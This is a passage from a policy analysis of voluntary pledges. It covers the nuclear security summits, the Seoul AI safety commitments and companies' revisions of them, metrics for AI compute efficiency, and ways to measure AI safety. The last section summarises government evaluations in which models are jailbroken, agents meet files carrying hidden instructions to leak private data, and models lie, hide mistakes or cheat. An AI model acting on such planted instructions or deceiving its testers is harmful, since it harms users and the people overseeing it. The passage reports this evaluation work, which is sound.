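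A completion rate counts every pledge equally, whether a country shipped out bomb material or ran a training course. It also depends on how much the country promised. Michelle Cann, who co-wrote one of the progress reports, warned that "the commitments on the books will not get the job done", according to the Arms Control Association's *New Report Finds NSS Process on Track, But More Work To Do*. It is also uncertain how much progress the pledges caused. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that only 22 countries still have weapons-usable material, down from more than 50, but American programmes to remove such material began well before 2010. At least eight participating states eliminated their stockpiles during the summit years.

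The meetings probably contributed a good deal to some of the improvements. A president who had announced a pledge on camera would face the same leaders two years later, and officials knew when they had to show progress. The pledges were also easy to check without a shared metric, since checking whether uranium had left Chile or Ukraine didn't require comparing the two countries' reactors. The process even strengthened binding law. Ratifications of an amendment extending the main treaty on protecting nuclear material rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, enough to bring the amendment into force.

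The leaders stopped meeting in 2016, partly because of what Laura Holgate, the chief US negotiator, calls "summit fatigue". A week before the last summit, the Arms Control Association warned in *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016) that the habit of regular pledging could disappear. The participants tried to preserve it by approving action plans for five existing bodies, including the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States also pressed governments to bring new pledges to the agency's ministerial meeting that December, with little success. The uranium already removed was not returned, but Holgate writes in her contribution to the 2018 report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that momentum had slowed and that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

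### What the companies promised at Seoul

The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 applied a similar method to companies. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, provides the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The promise is a process target with a deadline, and the framework is in effect the company's action plan.

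The companies agreed on what a framework should contain. They would assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, as appropriate, during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced, and explain how they chose them. They would describe their safeguards and what they would do if a model reached a threshold. As a last resort, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below the threshold. They also promised to assign internal responsibilities and resources, and to explain how outsiders help check their work.

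The text lacks most of the other parts of a usable plan. It has no baseline or expected effect, and each company sets its own thresholds. Companies can also withhold information from the public if disclosing it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit", though they should still share it with trusted actors such as their home governments.

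METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how the original signatories have done.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

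Ten of the sixteen companies have therefore kept the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that the three leading developers had detailed policies before they signed, so the Seoul pledge can have prompted at most seven of the ten to write one. Of the four companies that signed later, Magic and NVIDIA have published policies, but 01.AI and MiniMax have not. Neither has Zhipu, one of the original sixteen, so none of the three Chinese signatories has published a policy, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports.

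More than half of the twelve companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These announcements came in the last six weeks before the deadline or after it. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, although lawmakers in Europe and California were also moving towards requiring such documents.

The 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all twelve frameworks it compared include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the protection of model weights, the files of numbers that anyone would need to copy a model.

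The frameworks agree less on the harder parts of the Seoul text. METR found that nine set capability thresholds (defined levels of dangerous ability), nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies include all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that count, six of the sixteen original signatories had covered the central promises on paper. METR counted a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

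### Comparing thresholds

Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons, and several companies describe a similar concern in similar words, but the definitions METR collected differ in important ways.

| Company and level | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
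| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (policy of 2025) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon | No baseline in the definition |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Suppose a model could help a science graduate make a known pathogen but not spread it. The model would seem to cross OpenAI's threshold, but perhaps not Anthropic's, which also required help with deploying the weapon. Google DeepMind's definition would require the company to estimate the likely harm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each judge a model against a baseline without today's AI tools, so neither can easily argue that a new model is harmless because rivals already sell something as dangerous.

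Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty. Anterola, Ball and colleagues observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm the model is likely to cause. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's higher Critical level has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

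Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack, this is *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. If criminals made 1,000 attempts a year, succeeded 2% of the time and caused $1 million of harm with each success, the expected harm would be $20 million. If a model raised the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm would be $45 million, of which AI would account for $25 million. The method then adjusts this figure for how the company releases the model, since people can copy and modify a model with openly available weights.

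A common unit would let outsiders compare companies with quite different models and tests, roughly as fuel per tonne-kilometre does for airlines. But airlines measure their fuel, whereas nobody observes *N* and *P* with and without a given model. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative assumptions, and for biological weapons they find the evidence too thin to support any number. Companies would also have to agree on how much expected harm is too much, and METR (2025) notes that there is no consensus on the acceptable level of risk. For now, outsiders can compare the wording of the thresholds but can't reliably tell which company's is stricter.

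### Anthropic rewrites its policy

The Seoul text allows a company to revise the plan it wrote without the agreement of any government or fellow signatory. The companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons.

Anthropic has used this freedom often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because tests go out of date and the dangers change. Version 3.0, in February 2026, also changed what the company had promised to do. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant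 lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic explains that safety is "a collective action problem" because the overall risk of catastrophe depends on several developers, not just one. If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, it loses its place at the frontier and the rivals develop the dangerous capability anyway. Google DeepMind makes a related point in its own framework, which it says would protect society effectively only if other organisations provided similar protection.

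Critics can accept that reasoning and still object to the result. Transformer (February 2026) headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company weakens its conditions, others come under pressure to match it, which makes the collective problem worse. They also point out that version 3.0 dropped cyber operations as a category. The previous version said these capabilities might need safeguards but left the threshold undecided. Anthropic still tests its models for them, but its policy no longer commits it to apply safeguards if a test gives a particular result.

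The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, in which companies agreed not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise has no exception for companies in a close race. Anthropic could reply that it sets its own thresholds and that the text lets its approach evolve, and nobody has the authority to decide whether the change breaks the promise. The critics seem right that a pledge to pause is worth little if the company can withdraw it once pausing would mean falling behind competitors, because the pledge was meant for that situation. Anthropic's argument is a good reason to want a joint pledge but a weaker reason to abandon its own.

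The nuclear pledges were much less exposed to this problem. Ukraine could not have taken back its promise after the uranium had left for Russia. A safety framework consists mostly of promises about what a company will do later, when keeping them may be very costly, so the company can revise them at any time before they have any effect.

### Do self-written plans invite weak promises?

Participants who set their own pledges have an incentive to choose easy ones, and all three cases offer some evidence that they do. Most of the aviation plans that Mithal and Rutherford reviewed had efficiency measures but no clear emissions target. Governments at the nuclear summits did most of what they had promised but did not reach the collective goal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the companies' commitments so vague that outsiders would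 struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

Defenders of the approach reply that stricter terms would have kept many participants away. ICAO has plans covering nearly all international traffic, and every nuclear summit country made at least one pledge. The Seoul signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called their agreement a world first, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. But counting signatures overstates participation, since six of the original sixteen companies have still not published a proper framework. After the 2023 Bletchley summit, three of four major developers had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the early access to models that they had agreed to, according to the same Computer Weekly report.

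Self-written plans also show what participants can do. A regulator starting from nothing would not know whether a company could reasonably define a threshold for biological risk or commit to halting development, but some companies have already done so in writing. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. But the better practices were public and most companies had not adopted them, so publication alone did little to spread them.

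Even defenders of such pledges usually regard them as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Computer Weekly that regulation would have to accompany them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and considers voluntary company commitments the weakest in design, but includes them because they are the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems.

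Following the example of the nuclear summits, a few willing developers could raise the level of commitment through a joint pledge, without the consent of all sixteen signatories. They could agree, for example, to measure biological risk against the same baseline and to notify each other before changing a threshold. A joint pledge would partly answer Anthropic's complaint that a company acting alone achieves little. It would also need to set a date by which the companies must meet again and account for what they had done.

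## Measuring compute efficiency

Reviewers could check the nuclear summit pledges without a shared metric, but a pledge on compute efficiency needs one because participants can count both the useful output and the electricity or computation used to produce it in different ways. There are at least five candidate metrics.

| Metric | Formula | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total energy of the data centre ÷ energy of its computing equipment | Data-centre operators |
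| Operations per watt | Calculations per second ÷ power in watts | Chip makers and supercomputer rankings |
| Energy per token | Energy used to run the model ÷ tokens produced | Researchers, benchmark projects, some developers |
| Energy per completed task | Energy of all attempts, failures included ÷ tasks completed correctly | Mostly academic researchers |
| Training compute for a fixed capability | Calculations needed to train a model to a given test score, compared from year to year | Independent research groups |

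A higher figure is better for operations per watt, and a lower one for the other four.

### The building

A power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.5 means that a data centre's cooling, power conversion and lighting use half a unit of electricity for every unit its computers use. A data centre with no such overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. The second part of ISO/IEC 30134, an international series of standards for data centres, defines PUE, and other parts cover water use, reused heat and carbon emissions.

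The European Union has built a public rating scheme around PUE. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) began the first phase, in which operators report to a European database. In September 2026 the Commission adopted a second regulation, which turns those reports into public labels. According to Mondaq's *Data Centres*, the second regulation applies to centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, and the first labels are due by 15 August 2027. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union had two months to object to it.

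The label grades PUE from A (1.15 or less) to G (above 1.90) and grades water use on a similar scale (Linklaters, *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026). The law requires operators to report but not to improve. The label sets no limits on energy or water and does not show a centre's total electricity use, according to a Greek news report (InfoCom, *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων*, 2026). Most other data about individual centres remain confidential. The Commission is consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026.

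PUE does not measure what the computers do with their electricity. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised an early draft of the EU scheme for this omission, which can lower a centre's grade even when it uses less energy to do the same work. Suppose a centre's computers use 100 units of energy and the rest of the building uses 24, for a PUE of 1.24 and a B grade. The operator then installs servers that do the same work with 70 units. The rest of the building still uses 20, because some of its equipment runs regardless of load. Total energy use falls by 27%, but the PUE rises to 1.29 and the grade falls to C.

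Operators can also lower their PUE without saving energy. The small fans inside a server count as computing equipment, so an operator who lets them do more of the cooling moves energy from overhead to computing, the ratio's denominator. PUE also depends on where computing energy is metered. The July 2026 draft moved the meter from the power distribution unit, which feeds a group of server racks, to the racks themselves. Linklaters expects this to improve PUE values, but it seems likely to raise them, because energy lost between the distribution unit and the racks would no longer count as computing energy.

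*EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) presents the objection of CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. The objection has some force, since a centre in Finland can cool its servers with outside air for much of the year and one in southern Spain cannot. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028, and Linklaters reports that the review may consider indicators for the computing equipment and partial auditing of the data.

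### The chip

Operations per watt is a chip's calculations per second divided by its power, which gives calculations per joule. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers this way, and chip makers advertise similar figures for their products. A maker can raise the figure by quoting calculations on 4-bit numbers, which take less energy than those on 16-bit numbers. It can also quote a peak speed that the chip reaches only when it never waits for data from memory. Two chips with the same rating may therefore need quite different amounts of electricity to run the same model.

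*MLPerf Power* (2024) describes a standard method for measuring the energy that whole systems use on machine-learning workloads, from devices that draw microwatts to installations that draw megawatts. Contributors came from companies including Google, Intel and Fujitsu. Using a common workload leaves companies little freedom to choose a type of calculation that flatters their hardware. But participation is voluntary, so a company can enter a carefully tuned version of its best machine and leave out the ones its customers mostly use.

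### The token

Companies that run language models charge by the token and plan capacity in tokens, so many engineers also measure energy use per token. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) calls the token the "unit of account" of this economy and reports that running a trained model, called inference, accounts for up to 90% of its lifetime energy use.

*Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) calculates energy per token by multiplying the power drawn by the graphics processor (GPU, the chip that does most AI calculations) by the running time, then dividing by the number of tokens. This leaves out the energy used by the rest of the machine. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one server on which GPU readings missed 41 to 45% of the system's energy.

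A service can also lower its energy per token by writing longer answers. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that each request uses some energy regardless of the answer's length, and a longer answer spreads this energy over more tokens. Suppose a request uses 200 joules before the model writes anything, and each token then takes 1 joule. A 100-token answer uses 300 joules, or 3 per token. A 400-token answer uses twice as much energy, 600 joules, but only 1.5 per token. Developers also choose how their models split text into tokens, so a company that used shorter tokens would look more efficient on the same text.

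Serving many users at once also spreads fixed energy use across more tokens. Abkin and colleagues measured a median of about 10 joules per token for a 24-billion-parameter model that handled one request at a time. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 0.37 joules per output token for a model five times as large. The first figure was measured, the second was calculated, and the hardware differs, so they cannot be used to determine which model is more efficient. Without agreed test conditions, even figures reported in good faith can differ this widely.

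*Position* (2026), a paper from several Chinese universities, proposes holding output quality fixed and reporting joules per token together with accuracy, response time and an adjustment for PUE. That would prevent a company from claiming an efficiency gain after switching to a worse model. But holding quality fixed requires a test of output quality, and once such a test exists, it makes more sense to report joules per unit of work done than joules per token.

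### The completed task

Two invented services answer the same kind of database question. An automatic check decides whether each answer is right.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | 2 joules | 3 joules |
| Tokens per attempt | 600 | 500 |
| Energy per attempt | 1,200 joules | 1,500 joules |
| Correct answers per 100 attempts | 60 | 90 |
| Energy per completed task | 2,000 joules | 1,667 joules |

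Service A uses a third less energy per token than Service B but 20% more per correct answer, because it generates more tokens per attempt and fails more often. A regime that ranked the services by energy per token would reward the less efficient one. Energy per completed task, such as a correct answer, is energy per token multiplied by tokens per attempt and divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If the service also runs other software, such as a database, the energy that software uses is added to the total.

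Abkin and colleagues looked for this reversal in real systems. They tested AI agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with software tools, on 29 tasks ranging from database questions to bug fixes. They compared two versions of the same model, one that stored most of its weights in 4 bits and one that used 8. The smaller 4-bit version used 6 to 16% less energy per token on average, depending on the model and settings.

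On one sales query, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token but needed 59% more tokens. Its energy use outside the model, relative to energy use inside it, was slightly lower, by a factor of 0.94. Multiplying 0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 gives about 1.29, so the 4-bit version used 29% more energy per completed task. Both versions succeeded in all ten attempts, so failures don't explain the difference. In six of its ten attempts, the 4-bit version first submitted the right answer without the closing brace and had to submit it again.

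Most tasks showed no reversal. In each of three main comparisons, between eight and ten tasks seemed to reverse the ranking, but Abkin and colleagues calculated that chance would produce most of these reversals. Three per comparison held up. On those tasks, the version with the lower energy per token used a median of 66% more energy per completed task, and 3.5 times as much in the worst case. Averaged over all tasks, the 4-bit version used 17% more energy per completed task in one comparison and 8% less in the other two. An international body that published only such averages would hide the cases where the choice mattered most.

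The result also depends on the harness. In a rerun with longer sessions, the 4-bit version fixed 45 bugs and the 8-bit version 26, whereas each had fixed 28 under the tighter limits. All the tests used moderately sized models on a single GPU with one request at a time, and large commercial services work very differently.

A company could cheat on this metric by choosing easy tasks, using a lenient checker or leaving failed attempts out of the total. Abkin and colleagues recommend reporting energy per task alongside energy per token, including the energy used by failed attempts in the figure for successful ones, repeating every attempt, and stating which equipment the measurement covers. These rules would be a reasonable starting point for a shared protocol. They work best where software can check the answer, which it can do more easily for a database query than for a business plan.

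### What developers and public bodies publish

Outsiders can run efficiency tests on models they can download, but for most leading commercial models they depend on the developer. AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face, Salesforce and partners launched in 2025, measures the GPU energy that models use on 1,000 queries for each of several tasks and awards one to five stars. Whether the answers are correct does not affect the rating. Owners of closed models can choose to run the test themselves.

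Google published one of the more detailed company figures in August 2025. Elsworth and colleagues reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling, idle machines and ordinary processors. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Governments cannot use these two figures to determine which company is more efficient, because Altman published no method and a few very long requests would raise his average much more than Google's median.

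The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, writes standards for assessing the environmental effects of digital technology. It also works with a non-profit partner to report on the emissions and electricity use of large digital companies. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, estimates electricity use for the whole sector. Because nobody collects complete figures, it has to combine company reports with data on server shipments. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calls for closer cooperation with technology companies and for them to disclose their energy use more systematically.

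The EU requires data centres to report their energy use, and MLPerf Power provides a method for measuring the energy use of computing systems. Both supply part of what an efficiency target would need, but nobody yet requires developers to report energy per completed task under common rules.

### Training compute for a fixed capability

The last metric is the number of calculations developers need to train a model of a given ability. Researchers choose a test score and estimate, for each year, how many calculations it took to reach it. If the first model to reach the score took 900 units of compute and another matched it a year later with 300, efficiency improved threefold.

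Estimates of how fast compute efficiency improves vary widely. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others found that the training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed many tests on one scale and got higher estimates, though they were broadly consistent with earlier work. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a roughly 16- to 60-fold fall per year for 2023 to 2025.

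The estimates differ partly because the 2024 paper counted pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, whereas MIRI included later stages, such as the training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. MIRI also drew its trend line through the models that used compute most efficiently at each date. If the first model to reach a score used compute inefficiently, later gains look larger. In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, participants considered whether this problem applied to xAI's Grok. One replied that the rate was still high, at roughly 17 to 26 times a year, in capability ranges without such models. Critics also suspected that developers tune newer models to the tests.

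Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Most of the progress might come from better training data, in which case a developer without access to that data could not expect to keep up.

The metric leaves out inference, so a model that took little compute to train but uses a great deal to produce each answer would look efficient. A developer can also improve its figure by training a small model on a large model's answers and leaving the large model's compute out of the total. Outsiders would struggle to notice this because many developers do not publish how much compute they use.

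### Why a 2% target would require nothing

If ICAO's goal of 2% a year applied to AI training compute, developers would meet it without any extra effort. Signatories could report success every year even if the target led to no additional improvement. The compute required falls by 2% in about a week if efficiency improves threefold a year, and in less than two days if it improves 60-fold. The IEA says that energy per AI task has also fallen recently, by at least a factor of ten a year, and Google reported a 33-fold fall in a year for its median prompt.

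Power usage effectiveness (PUE) cannot fall below 1.0. If a data centre starts at 1.2 and meets a target of 2% improvement a year, it reaches that limit in nine years, after which the target is physically impossible to meet.

For metrics that improve quickly, negotiators could set the target relative to the expected trend. If a metric starts at *I* and would improve by a factor of *g* each year without a target, its business-as-usual value after *t* years is *I* ÷ *g*^*t*. A target 20% lower is 0.8 × *I* ÷ *g*^*t*. The table shows the results after two years, from a starting value of 100.

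| Assumed yearly improvement | Business as usual after two years | Target, 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| 16 times | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 60 times | 0.028 | 0.022 |

The 20% is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the trend. If negotiators assumed a threefold improvement and the true rate was 16-fold, developers who ignored the target would beat it by a factor of about 23. If negotiators assumed 16-fold and the true rate was threefold, a developer who landed 20% below the real trend, as the target intended, would still use 28 times the permitted amount. Reviewers would wrongly call the first group a success and the second developer a failure.

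One trend may not suit every participant, even if their chips and data centres are alike. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A small developer might have to wait for a large one to make such an advance and publish it.

Negotiators could instead agree on a method and leave the number open. Each year, reviewers would estimate how much the whole industry had improved and ask participants to do somewhat better. This avoids a two-year forecast, but a company that improves quickly makes its own next target harder, which gives it a reason to hold back some improvements. If the target did speed up the whole industry, the new trend would already include that effect, and reviewers could not separate the two. They could compare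 participants with companies outside the regime, but AI developers copy one another's methods within months, which would weaken the comparison.

### Efficiency and total electricity use

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. It expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand. The Antalya pledge's figure of a 50% rise at AI-focused centres also comes from the IEA, which expects these centres' electricity use to triple between 2025 and 2030. Total use is rising, and is expected to keep rising, even though energy per task is falling at a rate the IEA calls "unprecedented in energy history".

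Total electricity use can rise even as energy per task falls, if people use AI more. The IEA reports that the major providers' active users tripled over the past year. If energy per task fell to a tenth and total electricity use at AI centres rose by half, each user must have requested about five times as much work (3 × 5 × 0.1 = 1.5). This estimate is rough, because AI centres also train models and the figures cover different groups of companies. But heavier use per person fits the IEA's account that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. By contrast, replacing every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year.

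Economists use the term rebound for the part of an expected saving that disappears because a cheaper service attracts more use. William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

Whether total energy use rises depends on how strongly demand responds. If a developer halves both the energy and the price of a task, total energy use rises only if demand more than doubles. If customers ask for 41% more tasks, total energy use falls by 29% instead of the expected 50%, so about two-fifths of the saving is lost. If they ask for 2.8 times as many tasks as before, total energy use rises by 40%.

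Energy per AI task has plunged while total use has risen, but the first trend may not have caused the second. People may have started using coding agents because the agents became good enough to be useful, and would have paid more for them. Companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres in the hope of future profits, which has little to do with today's price per query. Measuring rebound, the extra use caused by efficiency gains, would require estimating how much less people would use AI if it had stayed expensive. The IEA's totals don't provide that estimate, and its High Efficiency scenario leaves rebound out by assuming the same demand for AI as its central projection.

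The strongest argument for a large rebound is that power and chips are scarce. The IEA describes a scramble for electricity, grid connections and advanced chips. A company that can get only 100 megawatts will normally use all of it. If its models become twice as efficient, it can serve twice as many requests or train a bigger model, and its electricity bill stays the same. Efficiency then increases output and saves almost no energy, however customers would respond to lower prices. The shortages may ease after 2030, and price would then matter more.

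Industry does not seem to be planning for lower demand. *歐盟AI能源效率門檻 牽動台廠商機*, reported from COP31 by 聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group, quotes an executive at Delta Electronics, which sells power equipment to data centres. If demand outgrows efficiency, he recommends higher voltages and small local grids that can take in more renewable power. The article also notes that the EU did not sign the Antalya pledge, although the EU's rating scheme is more specific than anything in the pledge.

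As in aviation, an efficiency target therefore needs an absolute target beside it. Total electricity use may also be easier to forecast than efficiency. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, the agency projected 945 TWh for 2030 in its 2025 report and 950 TWh a year later, and growth in 2025 matched its projections. Factories can make only so many chips and turbines in a few years, which limits total use even when software improves unpredictably. Negotiators could set an absolute target relative to that trend with far less guesswork.

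Compute efficiency targets would need data that companies prefer to keep private. *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, in The Brussels Times, reports that data centres in the EU used about 68 TWh in 2024 and may use 114 TWh by 2030, but the label will not show the public which centres account for the increase. A national target would also be easy to meet by moving computation abroad, since a company can process a query from Paris in a data centre in Texas.

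## Measuring AI safety

AI safety cannot be measured directly, whereas an electricity meter can show whether a data centre has met an energy target. Negotiators therefore have to choose something they can count and hope that it changes with the risk.

### What a target could count

A safety target could be based on evaluations that count dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or safeguard failures. It could also be based on the number of incidents in real use, or on whether developers followed a procedure.

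A capability target might require extra protection for any model that completes more than 10% of a set of simulated network break-ins. A low score is reassuring regardless of who uses the model, because a model that cannot break into networks cannot do so for criminals. But a capable model can also score low if its prompts, tools or settings are poor, so evaluators vary these until the score stops rising, a process called capability elicitation. METR (2026) focused on capabilities when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It thinks current models' lack of capability limits the risk of a catastrophic loss of control more than their good behaviour does, though it expects behaviour to matter more as models improve.

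A target for harmful tendencies might cap the share of tests in which a model lies or hides a mistake. A model that meets the target may still behave differently in situations evaluators didn't test. METR believes even the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators can vary the wording and setting, but they can't try everything that millions of users will.

Safeguards include the refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with harm. A higher blocking rate makes casual misuse harder, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 99.9%, the chance is still about 10%. A target could instead specify how many hours an expert should need to get past the safeguard. A model that refuses everything would also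 have a perfect blocking rate, so a good test includes harmless requests and counts refusing them as a failure. These measures are of little use for a model that users can download, because they can edit it until it stops refusing.

Incident counts have the great advantage of coming from actual use. But a fall in reported incidents can mean fewer failures, fewer users or weaker monitoring. Dividing by the number of users corrects for changes in use but not for changes in monitoring. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents in which the model misbehaved, and a regime that rewarded low counts would discourage developers from doing this. Counts also don't measure the risk of a kind of catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, because the count stays at zero however likely the catastrophe becomes.

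A process target, such as testing every frontier model before release, is the easiest kind to check. Meeting the target shows that a developer looked for dangers, but not what the developer found or whether the tests were any good. Negotiators can partly address this by specifying which tests to run.

Whatever evaluators count, they need a reason to think that the number is connected to harm. Some write a risk model, a theory of how the property they measure could lead to harm in the real world. Whether every evaluation should have one is still an open question, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute of discussions among government testers in San Diego in 2025. Participants noted that evaluations don't always measure risk.

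### The international testing network

Those testers belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, dropping the word "safety". *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement by the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, attributes the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi in February 2026 but remains a member.

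The Network has run three joint tests, mainly to learn how to test models rather than to rank them. AISI dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025. In the first, a pilot, members ran one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the members documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results, and they debugged the code together.

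The second test examined whether safeguards work in different languages. The third examined agents, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity. Singapore led the language test and the strand on fraud and leaks.

| | Language test | Agent test: leaks and fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models, one large and closed, one smaller and open |
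| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
| Material | 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking | 158 tasks, half on leaks and half on fraud |
| Graders | People and one AI judge | People and two AI judges |

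*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in the language test were weakest against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. In some languages, including Malay and Telugu, the models warned users about a harmful request and then gave part of the instructions anyway.

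The agent tasks were closer to everyday work. Some directly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others asked for something harmless, such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send out private data. In a third group, the agent might have to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. Seah, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that the tools were simulated, which made the tests less realistic but prevented real damage.

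The joint tests revealed several reasons why two laboratories might report different scores for the same model:

- Translation. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't enough. A translated prompt that keeps English names, for example, mixes two languages and makes a poorer test.
- AI judges. The AI judge in the language test was promising as a first check, but people still had to review its decisions, especially where the harm was subtle.
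- Human judges. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they read the same answer again, and most languages had only a few of them.
- Computing environment. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different environments for running the models, to see whether this affected the results.

Random variation seems to have mattered less in the language test. Singapore ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese prompts twice, and the testers considered the results consistent enough to use a single run. The Network still recommends more repetition.

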